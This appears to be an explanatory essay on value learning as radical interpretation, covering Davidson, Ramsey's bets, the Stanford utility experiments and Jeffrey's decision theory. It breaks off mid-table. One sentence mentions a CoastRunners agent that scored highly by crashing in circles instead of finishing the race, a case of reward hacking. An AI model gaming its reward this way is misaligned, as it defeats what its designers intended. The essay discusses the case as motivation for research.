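# Value learning as radical interpretation under the principle of charity

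## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

Radical interpretation is the task of working out what someone believes, wants and means from evidence that presupposes none of those things. The American philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis gave the task its classic statements in 1973 and 1974. Some artificial intelligence researchers now work on a similar task, value learning, in which a machine infers what people want by observing what they do. In both tasks, many different combinations of belief, desire and reasoning lead to exactly the same behaviour, so an observer has to add assumptions to settle on one. The most famous candidate is the principle of charity, which tells the observer to interpret people as mostly believing what the observer thinks is true and wanting what the observer thinks is good.

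### Three readings of an umbrella

A woman decides every morning whether to carry an umbrella. The sky always looks the same, grey with some chance of rain, but the umbrella is more trouble to carry when she has two bags and a long walk than when she has a free hand. Suppose an observer can score this trouble as a number and finds, after a few hundred mornings, that she takes the umbrella whenever the number is below 3 and otherwise leaves it at home.

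Start by assuming that she maximises expected utility, as decision theorists usually do. A utility is a number for how much a person wants an outcome, negative if she would rather avoid it. To get the expected utility of an action, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by the probability she gives it, and add up the results. If the woman takes the umbrella, she stays dry and pays the trouble, c. If she leaves it, she loses nothing on a dry day and loses L on a wet one, and she thinks a wet one has probability p. So taking it is the better choice exactly when

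c < p × L

and the switch at 3 tells the observer that p × L = 3. Perhaps she thinks rain is 30% likely and minds a soaking at 10. Perhaps she thinks it is 60% likely and minds a soaking at only 5. Both give 3, and so does a 1% chance of something she dreads at 300. Another thousand mornings would pin down the 3 more precisely and do nothing to split it.

Now suppose she chooses badly. She loves getting wet (a gain of 10), enjoys carrying things (a gain of c), thinks rain is 30% likely, and each morning picks the option with the *lower* expected utility. Taking the umbrella is worth c to her and leaving it is worth 3, so she takes it whenever c is below 3. This explanation is consistent with her recorded choices. The observer finds it implausible and rejects it because of what he already believes about people.

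There are three unknowns: what she believes, what she wants, and how she gets from the two of them to an action. Her behaviour shows only what they produce together. The example also makes the observer's task a little easier by supplying the numbers for trouble. Because she minds trouble, those numbers already include some information about her desires.

### Why beliefs and desires come in bundles

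Philosophers met this problem before anyone tried to build a machine that learns values. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel once defended logical behaviourism, which holds that statements about minds abbreviate statements about bodies. On this view, "Paul has a toothache" is shorthand for Paul's weeping, his gestures, and his answer when someone asks what the matter is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on behaviourism traces the most influential technical argument against the doctrine to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach in 1957, and illustrates it with an umbrella. A disposition to carry an umbrella can define the belief that it might rain only for people who want to stay dry, and it can define the desire to stay dry only for people who believe it might rain. Each definition depends on the other, so they are circular.

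The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives the example of Gene, who is sure it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he enjoys singing in the rain. The entry also describes psychologists who studied animal learning without referring to mental states. They typically kept their rats at a fraction of normal body weight so they could assume the rats wanted food, which means their experiments still relied on an assumption about desire.

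We cannot read a single belief or desire off an action, because each attribution depends on the others. This is called the holism of belief and desire. Davidson held that a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it together explain an action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of someone who flips a switch because she wants light and believes the switch will provide it. This dependence is easy to miss in everyday explanation, because people mention either the belief or the desire and let the listener supply the other. The listener nearly always can, since he shares most of the speaker's beliefs and many of her desires, but a radical interpreter may not rely on that shared background.

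Observing more behaviour sometimes helps. A bet on rain might reveal something about the woman's probabilities that the umbrella cannot, if the observer can assume that she understands the bet and bets sensibly. But even a complete record of choices can fail to separate belief from desire. Davidson and Lewis both drew on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, and Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that preferences in Jeffrey's theory fix only products of probability and utility. Their example is Karla, who likes the prospect of snow in London together with a successful career, and also the prospect of snow in Copenhagen together with a successful career. An interpreter could know every choice Karla is disposed to make and still be unable to tell which of the two she thinks more likely, unless her desires have no upper limit. Hattiangadi and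 Stefánsson doubt that people's desires are like that.

### The same problem in the language of machine learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A *state* is the situation at the moment of decision, here the grey sky and the day's trouble. An *action* is one of the available options, here taking the umbrella or leaving it. A *policy*, which economists often prefer to call a "decision rule", gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The woman's policy is to take the umbrella when the trouble is below 3. A *reward function* assigns a number to states or actions and represents what the subject wants. Rawat and Rust (2026) note in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function for chess is easy to write down: 1 for a win,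 −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

Most interesting decisions have consequences that arrive later, so the value of a policy adds up rewards over time:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward at the next step, and so on. E is the probability-weighted average, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This is expected utility again, applied to a sequence of choices.

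Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use the term *planner* for what turns a reward function into a policy. The planner includes the subject's rationality, biases and false beliefs, so the three unknowns of the umbrella case become two, the planner and the reward function. On the first reading, the woman has a planner that maximises reward given a 30% chance of rain, and a reward of −10 for getting wet. On the last reading, she has a planner that minimises reward, and a reward of +10 for getting wet. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a *decomposition* of that policy. Economists usually divide the unknowns differently. Rawat and Rust describe a tradition that assumes people maximise, then tries to recover their rewards, their discount factor and their beliefs about the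 consequences of their actions.

Whether any of this can succeed depends on *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one answer or only a class of answers. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, the data look the same whichever of them is true. No method, however sophisticated, can then tell them apart using any amount of those data alone.

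Some of these failures are harmless. Double every number in the umbrella case, the trouble included, and the woman's preferences stay as they were. Others are less comfortable, and a current example comes from the way developers train AI systems on people's comparisons between two options. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) the log-odds that a person picks one option over the other equal

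attention × (difference in reward) + default

where the default is a leaning that has nothing to do with the reward. Say people pick the first option 73% of the time, which makes the log-odds about 1. With attention at 1 and no default, the first option is better by 1. With attention at 1 and a default of 2, the *second* option is better by 1 and habit outweighs it. The paper contains a proof that such defaults exist for any rewards one cares to propose, so a larger model or more comparisons of the same kind will not help. Ruling out defaults altogether leaves attention multiplied by a difference in reward, which is the umbrella problem once more: a product with two unknown factors.

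Even if all the readings predict the same mornings, it matters which is true when somebody acts on the woman's behalf. Suppose a household robot knows from a perfect forecast that it will rain today and must decide whether to hand her the umbrella. If a soaking is worth −10 to her and carrying the umbrella today is worth −7, the robot should hand it over. If a soaking is worth only −5, it should not. If she loves the rain and picks badly, so that a soaking is worth +10 to her and carrying the umbrella +7, it should not either. *Regret* is the value lost, by the true reward function, through following a given policy instead of the best one. If a soaking is really worth −10 to her and the robot leaves the umbrella on its hook, she gets −10 when she could have had −7, a regret of 3.

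### Who asks, and what for

Davidson and Lewis wanted to know what makes it true that a person believes one thing and desires another, not how a robot could find this out. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson describe the interpreter of this tradition as an ideally rational being who knows every physical truth about a person, Karla, and tries to deduce her beliefs, desires and meanings from them. The interpreter is a way of asking a question about the world, which Lewis put as "how do the facts determine these facts?" If the deduction works, the physical facts determine the facts about Karla's mind. If two incompatible interpretations both remain possible, then either the interpreter lacks some principle or Karla's mind is less definite than it seems.

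Davidson allowed the interpreter to consider behaviour in its surroundings, whereas Lewis allowed all the physical facts, including those about the brain. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls Lewis's remark that his own version of radical interpretation is not a "real-life task", because nobody has that much information about anyone.

AI researchers face this task in practice, with much less information. They start from the problem that reward functions written by hand go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which never finished the course because it had found that it could score highly by crashing round in circles. For many tasks, nobody knows what reward function to write. Rawat and Rust repeat an example from earlier work, a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. Inferring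 the reward function from people's behaviour seems to avoid these problems. Copying the behaviour would be easier, but a copy inherits the person's mistakes and gives little guidance in situations the person never faced.

Economists have the same reason to study preferences as well as behaviour. Denmark taxed new cars heavily for so long, and with so little variation, that past data could not show directly what a lower tax would do. In a study described by Rawat and Rust, researchers therefore estimated what Danish drivers want and computed how they would behave under other taxes. Such an estimate also needs a view about what people expect. Manski (2004) observes in *Measuring Expectations* that the same choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that economists commonly deal with this by assuming what people expect.

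In the umbrella case, that means deciding what probability of rain to attribute to the woman. If it actually rains on three in ten of these grey mornings, an observer who follows the principle of charity attributes the true belief, 30%, to her and concludes that a soaking is as bad as 10 for her. Under the principle of humanity, the main rival to charity, an observer attributes the attitudes, including errors, that would be intelligible in someone with the subject's history and evidence. If the woman has just moved from a town where a sky like this meant rain six days in ten, this observer attributes a belief of 60% to her and concludes from the same behaviour that a soaking is only half as bad for her, at 5.

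Davidson argued that nobody can interpret anyone without charity, and Lewis proposed his own set of principles for interpretation. AI researchers call such a principle a *normative assumption*, meaning an assumption about the subject's reward or rationality that cannot be deduced from observing her. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that even an interpreter who prefers simple explanations needs some such assumption.

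For any interpreter, whether an imaginary being or a piece of software, we can ask what evidence it has, what it solves for, what it assumes, and what remains undetermined. In the umbrella example, the evidence is a record of the trouble and the woman's choice each morning. The observer assumes that she maximises expected utility and solves for p and L, but cannot determine how the 3 divides between them. Adding the principle of charity settles the division without any new observations, so an interpreter's definite answer may come entirely from its assumptions.

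Manski would rather measure expectations than assume them, which here means asking the woman how likely she thinks it is to rain. That is probably good advice for an economist. But an observer who uses her answer assumes that she is sincere and that he knows what her words mean, and a radical interpreter is supposed to work those things out too.

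## Ramsey's betting method and the Stanford experiments

In 1926 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how to use bets to separate the two factors in a product like the umbrella woman's p × L. His essay *Truth and Probability* appeared in 1931, a year after he died at 26. He starts with a bet whose two sides seem equally likely to her, uses it to measure what she wants, and then measures her other beliefs.

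### From one even bet to every other belief

The first bet has to concern something she does not care about in itself. Ramsey calls such a proposition *ethically neutral*. Take the proposition that the serial number on a banknote in a stranger's wallet ends in an even digit, and two prizes, a weekend away next summer and a bus ticket, of which she prefers the weekend. She can have the weekend if the digit is even and the bus ticket if it is odd, or the other way round. If she thought even digits more likely she would take the first bet, and if she thought odd ones more likely she would take the second. Suppose she is indifferent. Writing q for her probability of an even digit and u for utility,

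q × u(weekend) + (1 − q) × u(ticket) = q × u(ticket) + (1 − q) × u(weekend)

which simplifies to

(2q − 1) × (u(weekend) − u(ticket)) = 0

She prefers the weekend, so the second bracket is not zero, and q must be ½. The observer needed to know which prize she prefers, but not by how much. He also needed her probabilities for a proposition and its negation to add up to 1, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* lists as a presupposition of the method.

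Next, we set the scale of utility by assigning 1 to the weekend and 0 to the bus ticket. Both numbers are arbitrary, like the zero and the size of a degree on a thermometer. We then look for a prize such that she would be equally happy to have it for certain or to take an even bet between the weekend and the ticket. If that prize is dinner at a good restaurant, the dinner is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. In the same way, an even bet between the dinner and the bus ticket leads to a prize worth ¼, and repeated halving makes the scale as fine as the available prizes allow.

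With the scale in hand, the observer can turn to rain. He offers her the weekend if it rains on Tuesday and the bus ticket if it does not, and finds that she would swap this bet for a prize worth 0.3. Then

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0.3

so she thinks rain is 30% likely. Put that into p × L = 3 and a soaking is as bad as 10 for her. The rival reading, with a 60% chance of rain and a soaking at 5, is gone.

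Ramsey's bets don't rule out the perverse reading, on which her desires are reversed and she chooses badly. If that reading were true, she would still give the same answers to every bet, and the observer would get her beliefs right but her desires reversed. The bets separate belief from desire only in someone already assumed to choose well. Ramsey later came to see the numbers less as descriptions of psychology. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a 1929 postscript, he treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility.

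### Nineteen students and a nonsense die

Davidson tried the method on people years before he published the philosophy that made his name. He ran the experiment at Stanford in the spring of 1954 with Patrick Suppes, another philosopher, and Sidney Siegel, a psychologist. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) first described the experiment, and their book *Decision Making: An Experimental Approach* followed in 1957.

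Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee had already measured the utility of small sums of money at Harvard. They told their subjects the odds of each gamble and assumed that the subjects believed them. Davidson and colleagues objected that one could just as well assume that people value every extra cent equally, and use the same choices to work out what the subjects believed about the odds.

So they needed Ramsey's even bet, which was hard to find. They tried a coin, then odd and even numbers on a die, then whether two coins matched, but each time most students preferred to bet on one side. A die with the nonsense syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three finally worked. They chose these syllables because hardly anyone associates anything with them. Two more dice carried other pairs. In a typical test, a student chose between a bet that won 17 cents on QUG and lost 10 on QUJ, and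 one that lost 11 on QUG and won 17 on QUJ. Someone who finds the two syllables equally likely takes the first bet because its possible loss is a penny smaller. All nineteen students passed tests of this kind.

They were male students who had signed up through the university's employment service to do jobs such as stapling for a dollar an hour. On arrival they heard that they could gamble with their two dollars of wages instead. The experimenters fixed losing 4 cents at a utility of −1 and winning 6 cents at +1, and then asked what loss would make a gamble between it and the 6 cents as good as losing 4 cents for certain. If c is that loss,

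½ × 1 + ½ × u(c) = −1

and so u(c) = −3. For one student, c lay between 10 and 11 cents. The experimenters worked outwards from there to the sums worth 3, −5 and 5.

Anyone's answers can produce numbers like these, so the test is whether the numbers predict further choices. Since 1 + (−5) equals −1 + (−3), for example, a student should be indifferent between an even gamble on the sums worth 1 and −5 and an even gamble on those worth −1 and −3. Davidson and his co-workers stated a *representation theorem*, which is a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. If a person's preferences meet their conditions, her utility scale is fixed except for its zero and its unit. Such a theorem shows only that she can be described as having these utilities. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that concluding she really has them requires a further philosophical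 view.

Fifteen of the nineteen students passed. Twelve of those had utilities that were not proportional to money, so the theory predicted choices that a simple calculation in cents would have got wrong. Of the four who failed, two had been reluctant to gamble with their pay, and the other two were tense, asked for advice and seemed to know that they were choosing erratically. When a check failed, no one could tell which answer was at fault. Davidson and colleagues insist that a failure counts against the whole pattern of a student's choices rather than the particular choice that exposed it.

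The figure of fifteen slightly overstates the method's success. The first measured sum, c, comes from comparing a gamble with a sure loss, so a student who enjoys gambling will distort it, and every later sum depends on it. When a check suggested this distortion, the experimenters changed c by a cent and measured the later sums again. They did this for a third of the students, and they skipped the other checks that involved a sure outcome. However, when eight students came back days or weeks later, seven gave much the same answers, and three repeated their earlier results exactly.

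The last of Ramsey's steps, from utilities to new beliefs, got a shorter trial. The experimenters made a die that could land on only four sides, so that each side really had a probability of ¼, and found gambles on one side that left a student indifferent. Say he is indifferent between a gamble that yields a utility of 3 if the side comes up and −0.5 if it does not, and another that yields −3 and 1. Then

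3q − 0.5(1 − q) = −3q + (1 − q)

and q is 0.2, a little under the true value. They tested seven students, with three sets of prizes each. For five, the three sets gave compatible answers, and four of those five put the probability below ¼. For the other two the answers clashed. One student's choices implied a probability of at least 0.41 with one set of prizes and at most 0.35 with another, as if his belief about the die depended on what he stood to win. Seven people are too few to show much, and the experimenters said they included these results mainly to illustrate the method.

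A second experiment went worse. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, Davidson and Suppes offered seven music students gambles with classical LPs as prizes, and many of the choices were *intransitive*: a student would prefer one record to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. No set of utilities fits such preferences. Moscati thinks the records were probably too alike for most of the students. *A Non Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility* criticises one model in the 1957 book on theoretical grounds, because it allows a person to choose an action that is never better than another available action and sometimes worse.

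### If money is worth more in the rain

Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, claimed that their axioms lead to the "separate measurement" of the two quantities. The separation depends on the assumption, built into the Stanford equations, that a sum of money has the same utility whichever way the die falls.

Suppose the umbrella woman thinks rain tomorrow is exactly as likely as not, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her when it rains, because those are the days when she needs taxis. She will then be indifferent between winning $10 if it rains and winning $20 if it stays dry:

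½ × (2 × 10) = ½ × 20

An observer who supposes that a dollar is worth the same to her in any weather will write

q × 10 = (1 − q) × 20

and conclude that she thinks rain is 2/3 likely. More bets of this sort will not correct him. A woman who really does believe 2/3, and who values dollars equally in all weathers, makes exactly the same choices.

Only the products of probability and utility affect her choices. We can therefore replace her probabilities with any others, as long as every state she thinks possible keeps a probability above zero, and then rescale the utilities in each state so that every product stays the same. The new probabilities and utilities describe a different mind with the same preferences among bets.

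Economists call utilities of this kind *state-dependent*. In 1971 Robert Aumann described such a case to Leonard Savage, whose theory of subjective probability builds on Ramsey's and relies on acts that have the same outcome in every state. A man's wife needs an operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving it. He would rather bet on her survival than on a coin, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer using Savage's method would wrongly conclude that he thinks she will probably survive. *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, makes a similar point with exchange rates. If the rate between dollars and yen differs from state to state, an observer who treats the value of dollars as constant will derive different probabilities from a person's choices than one who treats the value of yen as constant. The choices do not determine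 which currency, if either, to treat this way.

Some economists have looked for additional evidence that would settle the matter. Jacques Drèze considered people who can make a state more or less likely, because what they will give up to change the odds carries information that bets on fixed odds do not. Karni, Schmeidler and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, used hypothetical choices. The observer asks the woman to imagine that rain has a probability of ½ and to choose between bets on that basis. If she then values $10 in the rain as much as $20 in the dry, money must be worth twice as much to her in the rain, and the observer can use this to infer her real belief from her real bets. This works if she can choose as though she held probabilities that are not her own, and if her desires don't change when she does. So the observer replaces one assumption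 about her with another, though perhaps a more reasonable one.

Ramsey's own version is more careful here than the laboratory one. For propositions that are not ethically neutral, his prizes are whole ways the world might go, including whether it rains, so $10 on a wet day and $10 on a dry day are different prizes with their own utilities. But then the woman has to rank prizes that no experimenter can supply, such as getting a wet Tuesday if a banknote's serial number ends in an even digit.

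The difficulty also affects the search for an even bet. Moscati interprets a preference for winning on heads as a belief that heads was more likely, but the students might simply have liked winning on heads. Similarly, a student who thought ZOJ only 1/3 likely, but enjoyed money twice as much when he won it on ZOJ, would have passed the test for an even bet. Nobody will believe this of nineteen students, but that disbelief rests on a view about what students care about, which the experimenters needed before they could measure anything.

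### What Davidson took from the laboratory

Davidson went on to study intransitive choice. In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974) he describes an experiment in which people chose between the same few options, two at a time, over many sessions. They received no payoffs until the end. At first their choices often formed cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Over time their choices became steadily more consistent, although nobody rewarded them for consistency. When Davidson counted the option a person chose more often from each pair as the one she preferred, almost all the cycles disappeared. He could not find a formal theory that explained this, and he gave up experimental psychology.

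Davidson's *Hempel on Explaining Action* (1976) argues that, instead of treating such experiments as tests of whether people conform to decision theory, it is at least as plausible to assume that they do and treat the experiments as tests of a method for finding out what they prefer. If a student chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, he may have no consistent preferences, but he may also have changed his mind, or a single choice may be a poor guide to what he prefers. Davidson and Marschak's *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958) had already started from the observation that people do not always choose the same way between the same options. Value learners now allow for this by assuming noisy rationality, which means that people choose better actions more often, but not always.

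A critic could reply that Davidson was protecting the theory from bad results. Suppes evidently did not fully accept Davidson's view, since he says in *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science* that the two had come to disagree about psychology as a science, and about science in general. But Davidson was right that choices alone do not test the theory. Someone first has to decide which choices reveal a preference, and how the person choosing understood the options.

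That second decision is why he eventually dismissed Ramsey's method as a starting point for radical interpretation. As Hattiangadi and Stefánsson explain, the experimenter has to describe the bets in sentences that the subject understands, so he must know her language before he can discover what she believes and wants. The Stanford students listened to a page of instructions in English before they threw a die. Only one student's utilities shifted a good deal between sessions. He was a foreigner who had some difficulty with English, and Davidson and colleagues suspected that this was the reason. If they were right, their record of his desires partly reflected how well he understood English.

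## Davidson's radical interpreter

An interpreter who does not know the subject's language must work out what her words mean as well as what she believes and wants. Davidson's solution extends an idea that two other philosophers had applied to narrower problems. In 1959 Neil Wilson asked how we can tell whom a speaker means by a name. In his example, Charles says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, met a violent death on the Ides of March, was addicted to a Latin construction called the ablative absolute, and married Boadicea. Four of these statements are true if "Caesar" names the Roman general, but only one is true if it names Prasutagus, the ancient British king who married Boadicea. Wilson proposed that a name stands for whoever makes the most of the speaker's statements true, and he called this the principle of charity.

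W. V. Quine took up the principle in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagined a linguist translating an unknown language by watching its speakers. Suppose the linguist reports that they accept sentences of the form "p and not p". Quine thought the linguist had more likely mistranslated "and" or "not" than found speakers who believed plain contradictions. He treated this as common sense about translation. Davidson applied charity to everything a speaker believes, and he thought interpretation was impossible without it.

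### Holding belief steady

In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson asked what evidence could support an interpretation of a speaker's words without presupposing one. He answered that the evidence is which sentences the speaker *holds true*, and in what circumstances. An interpreter who doesn't know what a sentence means can often still tell that the speaker holds it true, because the speaker asserts it and seems sincere.

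The interpreter tries to use this evidence to build a theory of truth, modelled on the work of the logician Alfred Tarski. The theory is a finite set of rules about words and ways of combining them, and it gives the conditions under which each of the language's infinitely many sentences is true. Gross explains in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* that Davidson claims knowing an appropriate theory of this kind would put someone in a position to understand the speaker.

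Suppose Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise. The sentence could mean that it is raining, and Kurt notices the rain, or it could mean that the weather is dry, and Kurt believes it is dry exactly when it is raining. Both interpretations fit everything he has ever said. In a 1980 essay included in *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson sums up the problem as "sentence held true plus interpretation equals belief". The interpreter can observe only which sentences Kurt holds true.

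Davidson's solution, which Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas describe in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, is to hold belief fixed while working out meaning. The interpreter assumes that most of Kurt's beliefs are true by the interpreter's own standards. If Kurt says "Es regnet" when it is raining, the interpreter assumes he believes it is raining and infers that this is probably what the sentence means.

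This does not require Kurt to be right every time. If he holds the sentence true while standing under a tree that is still dripping after a shower, the interpreter can treat this as a mistake anyone might make there. Davidson came to think that agreement on what anyone can openly observe matters more than agreement on what is hidden, and that agreement on general laws matters more than agreement on particular cases. A teaching page from Lander University records that he later divided charity into two principles. The interpreter looks for logical consistency in the speaker's thought (coherence) and takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world that the interpreter would respond to (correspondence).

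### Whether an interpreter could do without charity

Davidson later called the word "charity" a misnomer, because it suggests being kind to people. In "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) he prefers "rational accommodation", and he describes it as the only policy available to anyone who wants to understand others. One reason is that the interpreter has little evidence. If he could attribute any beliefs to Kurt, he could assign any meaning to Kurt's sentences and explain every mismatch with the facts as Kurt's error. Nothing Kurt did would then count against any interpretation of him, so the interpreter has to limit how much error he attributes.

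Davidson also had a deeper reason, about what makes a belief about one thing rather than another. A child who thinks that clouds are made of wool is wrong about clouds. But if she also does not believe that clouds are in the sky, that they are white or grey, or that they drift and sometimes bring rain, there is little reason to say that her mistake is about *clouds*. Davidson thought that, in the plainest cases, a belief is about whatever regularly causes it. If rain regularly causes Kurt to hold a sentence true, the interpreter can do no better than to take the sentence to mean that it is raining, and it follows that Kurt is usually right.

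The argument from evidence proves less than Davidson wanted. The interpreter must hold belief steady, but he could do so by attributing the errors he would expect from someone in Kurt's position. If Kurt hears a recording of rain in a windowless room and holds "Es regnet" true, an interpreter who foresees that mistake learns as much about the sentence as one who watches Kurt in a downpour. This is the idea behind the principle of humanity.

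The argument about clouds and causes is better, but it covers only obvious matters. It gives an observer good reason to think that the umbrella woman sees a grey sky when there is one, but almost no reason to think that she estimates the chance of rain correctly. She can be badly wrong about the odds and still clearly have a belief about rain. So an observer who assumes she believes the true figure of 30%, and concludes that a soaking is as bad as 10, is relying on a stronger kind of charity than Davidson's best argument supports.

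A charitable interpretation also depends on who the interpreter is. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that three people with different beliefs, desires and evidence would each interpret Karla charitably but differently. Davidson's ranking of agreements helps, since the three probably agree about rain and coffee even if they disagree about God and inflation. But he admitted he did not know how precise such rules could become.

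Davidson used this account to draw conclusions about minds as well as interpreters. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes how he inferred the norms that govern belief from the constraints on a successful interpreter. This inference needs some reason to think that having beliefs and being interpretable go together, and Davidson thought they did. In his view, a creature that we could not in principle understand in terms of our own beliefs and values would have no thoughts at all, rather than strange ones. *Rambling thoughts on rambling topics* defends charity more cautiously, suggesting that people who drop it from their theories may no longer be talking about the same phenomenon. That may be so, but it leaves open how much charity the phenomenon requires.

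### Adding desire

The 1973 method leaves out desire, which makes it harder to work out even what a speaker means. Kurt may say "Es regnet" because he is practising his German or wants to keep somebody indoors, so the interpreter cannot tell that he holds the sentence true without assuming something about his aims. Knowing only whether a speaker holds a sentence true is also not enough to interpret much of language. To interpret a word like "infection", which is not closely tied to what people can see, the interpreter needs to know how strongly the speaker thinks one sentence supports another.

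An experimenter can use decision theory to infer a subject's degrees of belief, but only after understanding the subject's language. Davidson therefore tried to solve for belief, desire and meaning together. His "unified theory", set out in 1980 and revisited in 1985 and 1990, starts from a single kind of observation, that a person *prefers one sentence to be true rather than another*. He thought an interpreter might observe this without knowing what either sentence means.

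Ramsey's bets are no use at this point, because the interpreter cannot tell whether the woman understands that her prize depends on the rain. Davidson turned instead to Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which has no bets in it. Jeffrey gives each proposition a probability and a *desirability*, which is roughly how welcome the news would be that it is true. A tautology, such as "it will snow tomorrow or it won't", is no news to anyone, so its desirability is 0. Suppose two sentences s and t cannot both be true. Write p and q for their probabilities, and a and b for their desirabilities. Then

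desirability of "s or t" = (p × a + q × b) / (p + q)

In words, the news that one of them is true is as welcome as the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Now let t be the negation of s. One of the two must be true, so the left side is 0 and q is 1 − p, and we can solve for the probability of s:

p = 1 / (1 − a/b)

Davidson illustrates this with two pieces of good news, that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. Both might have a desirability of 1. A nuclear war would be terrible news, perhaps −9,999, while not finding a quarter would be only slightly bad news, perhaps −0.001. The formula then gives a probability of 0.9999 for no war and about 0.001 for finding the quarter.

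To use the formula, the interpreter has to know which sentence is the negation of which and recognise at least one tautology. Davidson proposed to find both by looking for the connective "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke. The other connectives that matter here, such as "not", "and" and "or", can all be defined from it. If the woman's language has an expression O that joins pairs of sentences and means "not both", then "S O S" means "not both S and S", which is equivalent to "not S". For any sentence X, "X O (X O X)" means "not both X and not X", which is a tautology.

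If it would be good news that S is true, it cannot also be good news that S is false. So if "S O S" means that S is false, she must never prefer both S and "S O S" to the tautology. The interpreter looks for an expression that fits this pattern whatever sentence he puts in for S. The word "and" would fail, because "S and S" means the same as S, and she would often prefer both to the supposed tautology. The "if" of elementary logic would pass, because "if S then S" is itself a tautology. Davidson rules it out by requiring that she prefer some sentences of the form "S O S" to others. He arrived at this version after the logician Stig Kanger showed him why an earlier one would not work.

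The next step depends on a representation theorem that the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved in 1966. If a person's preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and desirabilities that obey Jeffrey's averaging rule and reproduce her whole ranking. One condition is that if s and t cannot both be true and she prefers s to t, then "s or t" falls between them in her ranking.

By now the interpreter has numbers for every sentence but understands only the sentences' connectives. To find out what the sentences mean, he watches what changes their probabilities for the speaker. The probability of one sentence rises to nearly 1 when she is out in a downpour and somewhat less when she peers through a dirty window, so he guesses that it means it is raining. When she comes to believe another sentence, which he thinks is about a patter on the roof, the first becomes more probable, and this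 supports both guesses. He then works towards words that are further from observation. Once he knows what a sentence means, he also knows what she believes when she believes it and what she wants when she wants it to be true.

Davidson wanted to show that the evidence and the assumptions are together enough to work out what is in someone's mind from their preferences. He did not suppose that anyone learns a language this way. Even as a thought experiment, the procedure has some unresolved problems. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson find it puzzling how the interpreter could tell whether Karla chooses a sentence because she wants it to be true or because she thinks it is true. They also report an objection from the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz that Bolker's theorem needs more propositions than any language has sentences.

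### Agreement about values

"Expressing Evaluations" extends charity to values. Davidson leaves aside explicit value judgements, such as "It would be good if poverty were eradicated", and starts from the attitude of wanting the sentence "Poverty is eradicated" to be true. A belief and a desire can then have the same sentence as their object, so he can argue about desire much as he argued about belief. What a person wants depends on the things that cause her to want it, and the interpreter can identify those causes only among things he also notices and responds to. He therefore has to assume that what they cause her to want is basically similar to what he would want. Davidson concludes that thinking creatures "necessarily share their leading values with us".

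Davidson accepts that people disagree about some things. Suppose a woman refuses lunch on a holy day. An interpreter with no religion is puzzled until he sees that keeping a promise, or self-control, matters more to her than being hungry. He would weigh these differently, but he recognises them as reasons. If he recognised nothing in her refusal as a reason, he would start to wonder whether he had understood what she was doing.

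It is less clear what this agreement contributes to the method. The interpreter gets meanings from what raises and lowers the probabilities, and the objects of her desires follow from the meanings. If she turned out to want hunger and cold, every step would still work. But the agreement could matter earlier, when he decides which of her movements show a preference and in which direction. Suppose he always takes her to prefer what she turns down. Every desirability then changes its sign, but the probabilities stay the same and Jeffrey's averaging rule still holds. Even the test for "not both" still works, because it treats good and bad news alike. This is the perverse reading of the umbrella woman again, and the natural objection is that nobody wants to be wet, hungry and in pain.

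So Davidson's claim that we cannot begin interpreting someone without shared values has some merit, but those values are very general. An observer may be quite certain that the woman dislikes getting soaked, as he does, and have no idea whether a soaking is worth −5 or −10 to her.

### Same preferences, different beliefs

The numbers for belief have a more serious problem, which Jeffrey knew about and Davidson acknowledged in 1980. Take any probabilities p and desirabilities d that fit a person's preferences, with tautologies at 0, and replace them as follows:

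new p = p × (1 + c × d)

new d = d / (1 + c × d)

Here c is any number that keeps 1 + c × d above zero for every sentence. The product of the two new numbers is still p × d, so the averaging rule holds. If one sentence was more desirable than another, it still is, so no preference changes.

Suppose that the umbrella woman would like her sister to visit tomorrow, and that she does not care whether the serial number on a stranger's banknote ends in an even digit. With c = 0.5, the two sets of numbers might be these:

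| Sentence | p | d | New p | New d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My sister visits tomorrow | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.67 |
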